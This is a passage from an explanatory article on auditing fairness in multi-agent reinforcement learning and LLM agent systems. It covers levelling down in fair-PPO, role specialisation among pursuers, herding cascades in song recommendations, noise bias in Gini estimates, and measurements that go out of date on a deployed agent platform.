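Many settings of α and β reduced the gap, but the agents collected less, and the loss tended to grow as the gap shrank. The Gini coefficient of the whole population didn't get worse. Agents with the fairest policies spent much of their time ripening bushes, which also helps others, while agents with the least fair ones mostly ate. FEN had the smallest group gap of all the methods but by far the worst Gini coefficient and average reward, because its agents ate the berries until few were left.

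In an earlier version of the paper, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced the gap between fast and slow agents by up to 50–60%. In the four fairest policies, the fast agents lost 45–56% of their reward compared with ordinary PPO, and the slow agents lost 44–53%. This is levelling down, because the slow agents also lost about half their reward, though La Malfa and colleagues present it as a sacrifice that both groups share.

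It also makes the smaller gap less impressive. Under one of these policies, both groups lost 47%, which shrank the gap by 47% but left the fast agents just as far ahead in percentage terms, as in the last row of the table. An equal percentage loss also leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, which may be part of the reason it held steady.

The second test is a simulated hospital, where three learning agents direct patients, escorts and doctors. Some patients have an impairment and move slowly, and the gap is between their rewards and those of the others. The hospital receives 300 patients a day:

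| Method | Patients treated per day | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 106 | 6.8 |
| Fair-PPO, smallest gap | 69 | 5.3 |
| FEN | 223 | 11.8 |
| SOTO | 240 | 9.1 |

The hospital with the smallest gap treated less than a third as many patients as the one run by SOTO, and an impaired patient would probably choose SOTO's. An auditor should therefore report each group's average next to the gap, because the gap alone doesn't show whether the disadvantaged group gained anything.

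Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. If slow agents that like red berries trail the fast ones by 4 points and slow agents that like blue berries lead by 4, the overall gap is 0 when the subgroups are the same size. La Malfa and colleagues also train on a version that measures the gap separately for each colour and adds the absolute values, which would give 8 here.

### Roles within a team

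Agents with identical abilities can also end up with very different rewards, because a team may work best when its members specialise. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021) describes three pursuers that chase an evader. A capture earns 50 points, and each step without one subtracts 0.1. When each pursuer got only its own reward, the team did badly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader, but when each got the sum of all three rewards, the team kept catching the evader even when the pursuers were half as fast.

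The pursuers learned to cooperate from the shared reward, but one made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it. Nobody had assigned these roles, and which pursuer became the capturer depended on how training happened to go.

The paper's measure of fairness does depend on identity, because it is the mutual information between an agent's identity and the rewards, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose an auditor picks one of the three pursuers at random and asks whether it made the capture. If the same pursuer always does, knowing which one the auditor picked removes all the uncertainty, about 0.92 bits. If the capturer changes at random, knowing the identity doesn't help and the measure is 0, although one agent still gets everything in each episode. Like average returns, the measure detects favouritism but not inequality within episodes.

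The remedy is to give all the pursuers the same policy. If two of them swap positions, they also swap actions, so over many random starting positions none has an advantage. The paper proves that the mutual information is then zero, provided the pursuers are equally capable and start from interchangeable positions. In the experiments, captures were spread evenly.

Pursuers with the same policy can't take on fixed roles. Once they were slower than about 90% of the evader's speed, their success rate fell much more sharply than that of pursuers with separate policies. A softer version penalises each pursuer for acting differently from its teammates. With a moderate penalty, fairness reduced success only slightly until speed fell below about 80% of the evader's. Below that speed, only teams with roles did well. The measure of fairness also improved for slow pursuers with separate policies, but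 only because they all rarely caught anything.

### The same inequality with different winners

Chance can also decide who wins in much larger groups. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had language models recommend songs, so the models are the allocators and the 48 songs are the recipients. Each agent saw the titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

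For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues set up one world in which 1,440 agents chose independently. They also set up sixteen separate worlds of 720 agents each, in which agents acted one after another and saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Songs appeared in random order in eight of these worlds (weak influence) and with the most recommended first in the other eight (strong influence).

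The Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of recommendations averaged 0.446 when the agents chose independently, 0.706 under weak influence and 0.794 under strong influence. The songs were the same throughout, so the increase came from the agents copying one another.

Which songs won was largely a matter of luck. With only two songs, if one gets 80% of the recommendations in one world and the other gets 80% in a second world, the Gini coefficient is 0.3 in both, but each song's share differs by 60 percentage points between them. Hashemi and colleagues measured this difference across all pairs of worlds and found that it rose under social influence for every model. In the most extreme case, the small model Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the songs' shares of the first 30 agents' recommendations had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares of the remaining agents' recommendations. The correlation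 with the songs' popularity under independent choice was only 0.118.

The Gini coefficient also missed much of the effect of strong influence. It was higher under strong than under weak influence for only 9 of the 13 models, which could be chance, while the distance between the agents' recommendations and the independent ones was larger for 12.

An auditor who saw only one run of the system could conclude that the winning songs won because they were better. To check, the auditor has to restart the system several times and compare which recipients come out ahead. This matters for any allocator that learns from its own earlier choices, as many schedulers and recommenders do.

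### When equal agents look unequal

The independent world had twice as many agents as the others, so Hashemi and colleagues drew samples of 720 from it before comparing Gini coefficients. Sample size matters because random variation makes the coefficient larger.

Suppose ten agents have exactly the same true average return, μ, and an evaluator estimates each average from a limited number of episodes. Each estimate has a standard error σ of 20% of μ, which is what 25 episodes give if returns vary from episode to episode by as much as their mean. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the Gini coefficient follows in four steps:

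1. The difference between two estimates is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√2.
2. The average size of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s is s·√(2/π). The average gap between two agents is therefore 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, which is 0.226μ.
3. As 10 of the 100 pairs match an agent with itself, the average falls to 0.203μ.
4. Dividing by twice the mean gives 0.10.

If n agents have the same true outcome μ, and each is measured with independent normal error of standard deviation σ, the measured Gini coefficient is about (n − 1)/n · (σ/μ)/√π. Ten such agents could therefore have a measured coefficient of 0.10.

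The lowest estimated return, by contrast, is too low. The lowest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst-off of these ten equal agents appears to earn 31% less than it really does. With a hundred agents the error is 50%. The lowest estimate belongs to whichever agent had the worst luck, and that luck tends to be worse when there are more agents. So the agent an auditor identifies as worst-off may be no worse off than the rest.

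Other measures of spread have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined those that engineers use to compare a model's accuracy across groups of people and found that all of them tend to overstate the differences. For the variance they give an exact formula:

expected variance of the estimates = true variance + average squared standard error.

If ten equal agents each earn 10 points with a standard error of 2, their estimated scores will have a variance of about 4, all of it noise. Subtracting the average squared standard error from that variance removes the bias.

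A different bias arises when the agents are themselves a sample, such as ten users out of a million. The raw Gini coefficient then tends to be too low, because a small sample often misses the extremes. The usual remedy is to multiply it by n/(n − 1), the same factor that corrects for team size. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) traces this remedy to three papers published between 1979 and 2009. The correction doesn't remove the effect of noise in each agent's average, and it raises the spurious Gini coefficient from 0.10 to 0.11.

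### Separating inequality from noise

Quadrupling the number of episodes only halves the standard error, and so only halves the spurious Gini coefficient. In the example, the spurious coefficient is 0.10 with 25 episodes, 0.05 with 100 and 0.01 with 2,500.

To estimate the minimum return, an auditor can split the episodes in half, use one half to find the agent with the lowest average, and use the other to estimate that agent's return. The estimate for that agent is unbiased because the second half wasn't used to choose the agent. It may be slightly too high as an estimate of the true minimum, because the auditor may have picked the wrong agent. The ordinary estimate, which is the lowest average over all episodes, is biased downward, so the two together give a rough range.

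A common way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the recorded episodes with replacement and recomputes the measure each time. Lum and colleagues point out that this resampling adds noise to what is already in the data. For the ten equal agents, the resampled Gini coefficients would average about 0.14, further from the true value of 0 than the original reading of 0.10. An auditor who trusted the resulting interval could wrongly conclude that the agents are unequal. Lum and colleagues correct the variance for both sources of noise. On a standard set of income data, differences between groups were significant before the correction but not after it.

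A simpler check for learning agents is to compare the measured Gini coefficient with the values equal agents would produce under the same noise. The auditor randomly shuffles the returns among the agents within each recorded episode, averages each agent's returns over episodes, and computes the Gini coefficient. Repeating this a thousand times shows which values chance alone produces. For the ten agents in the example, fewer than one in twenty of these values would exceed 0.15, so a measured coefficient of 0.20 would be good evidence of a real difference between agents, but 0.12 would not.

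None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Ten thousand episodes give a precise estimate for one trained team, but repeating the training with a different random seed may produce a different result. Evaluators should therefore train several teams, apply the measure to each and report the range.

Averaging each agent's returns across runs before computing the Gini coefficient can hide inequality, just as averaging across episodes can. If a different one of three pursuers made all the captures in each of three runs, the Gini coefficient would be 0.67 in every run but 0 after averaging.

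### Readings that expire

A fairness measurement describes a particular joint policy, so it can go out of date when any agent changes. With the two delivery robots at the doorway, if A always yields and B always goes, their returns are 1 and 3 and the Gini coefficient is 0.25. If the operator replaces B with a robot that always yields, both earn 2 and the coefficient is 0, although A's policy hasn't changed.

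Agents that keep learning after deployment can cause such changes without anyone replacing them. The rules can also change. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, studied a public platform where 22 agents, each running a different language model, earn credits for contributing reasoning steps. On October 19, 2026, the four most active agents had 97.2% of the total activity score, and six days later they had 49.4%.

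In that time the platform had changed its taxes, its rewards and the way agents choose actions, so Lei and Lei can't say what caused the drop. The ten most active agents still had at least 92% of the score, so activity had spread to only a few more agents. The first author created the platform, so this isn't an independent audit, but it shows how quickly a measurement of concentration can become outdated. The public rewards page also kept showing old values after the change. Since published rules may be wrong, an auditor should measure what agents actually received.

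Measuring more often leaves fewer episodes for each measurement. An auditor who uses only the latest 25 episodes will react quickly to changes, but will see a Gini coefficient of about 0.10 even if the ten agents are equal. Waiting for 2,500 episodes nearly removes the noise, but by then the agents may have learned to behave differently. If the operator can pause learning, the auditor can freeze a copy of all the policies, run as many episodes as necessary and record which version the result describes. The auditor can also pair the frozen policies with new partners to see how much the result depends on the current ones.
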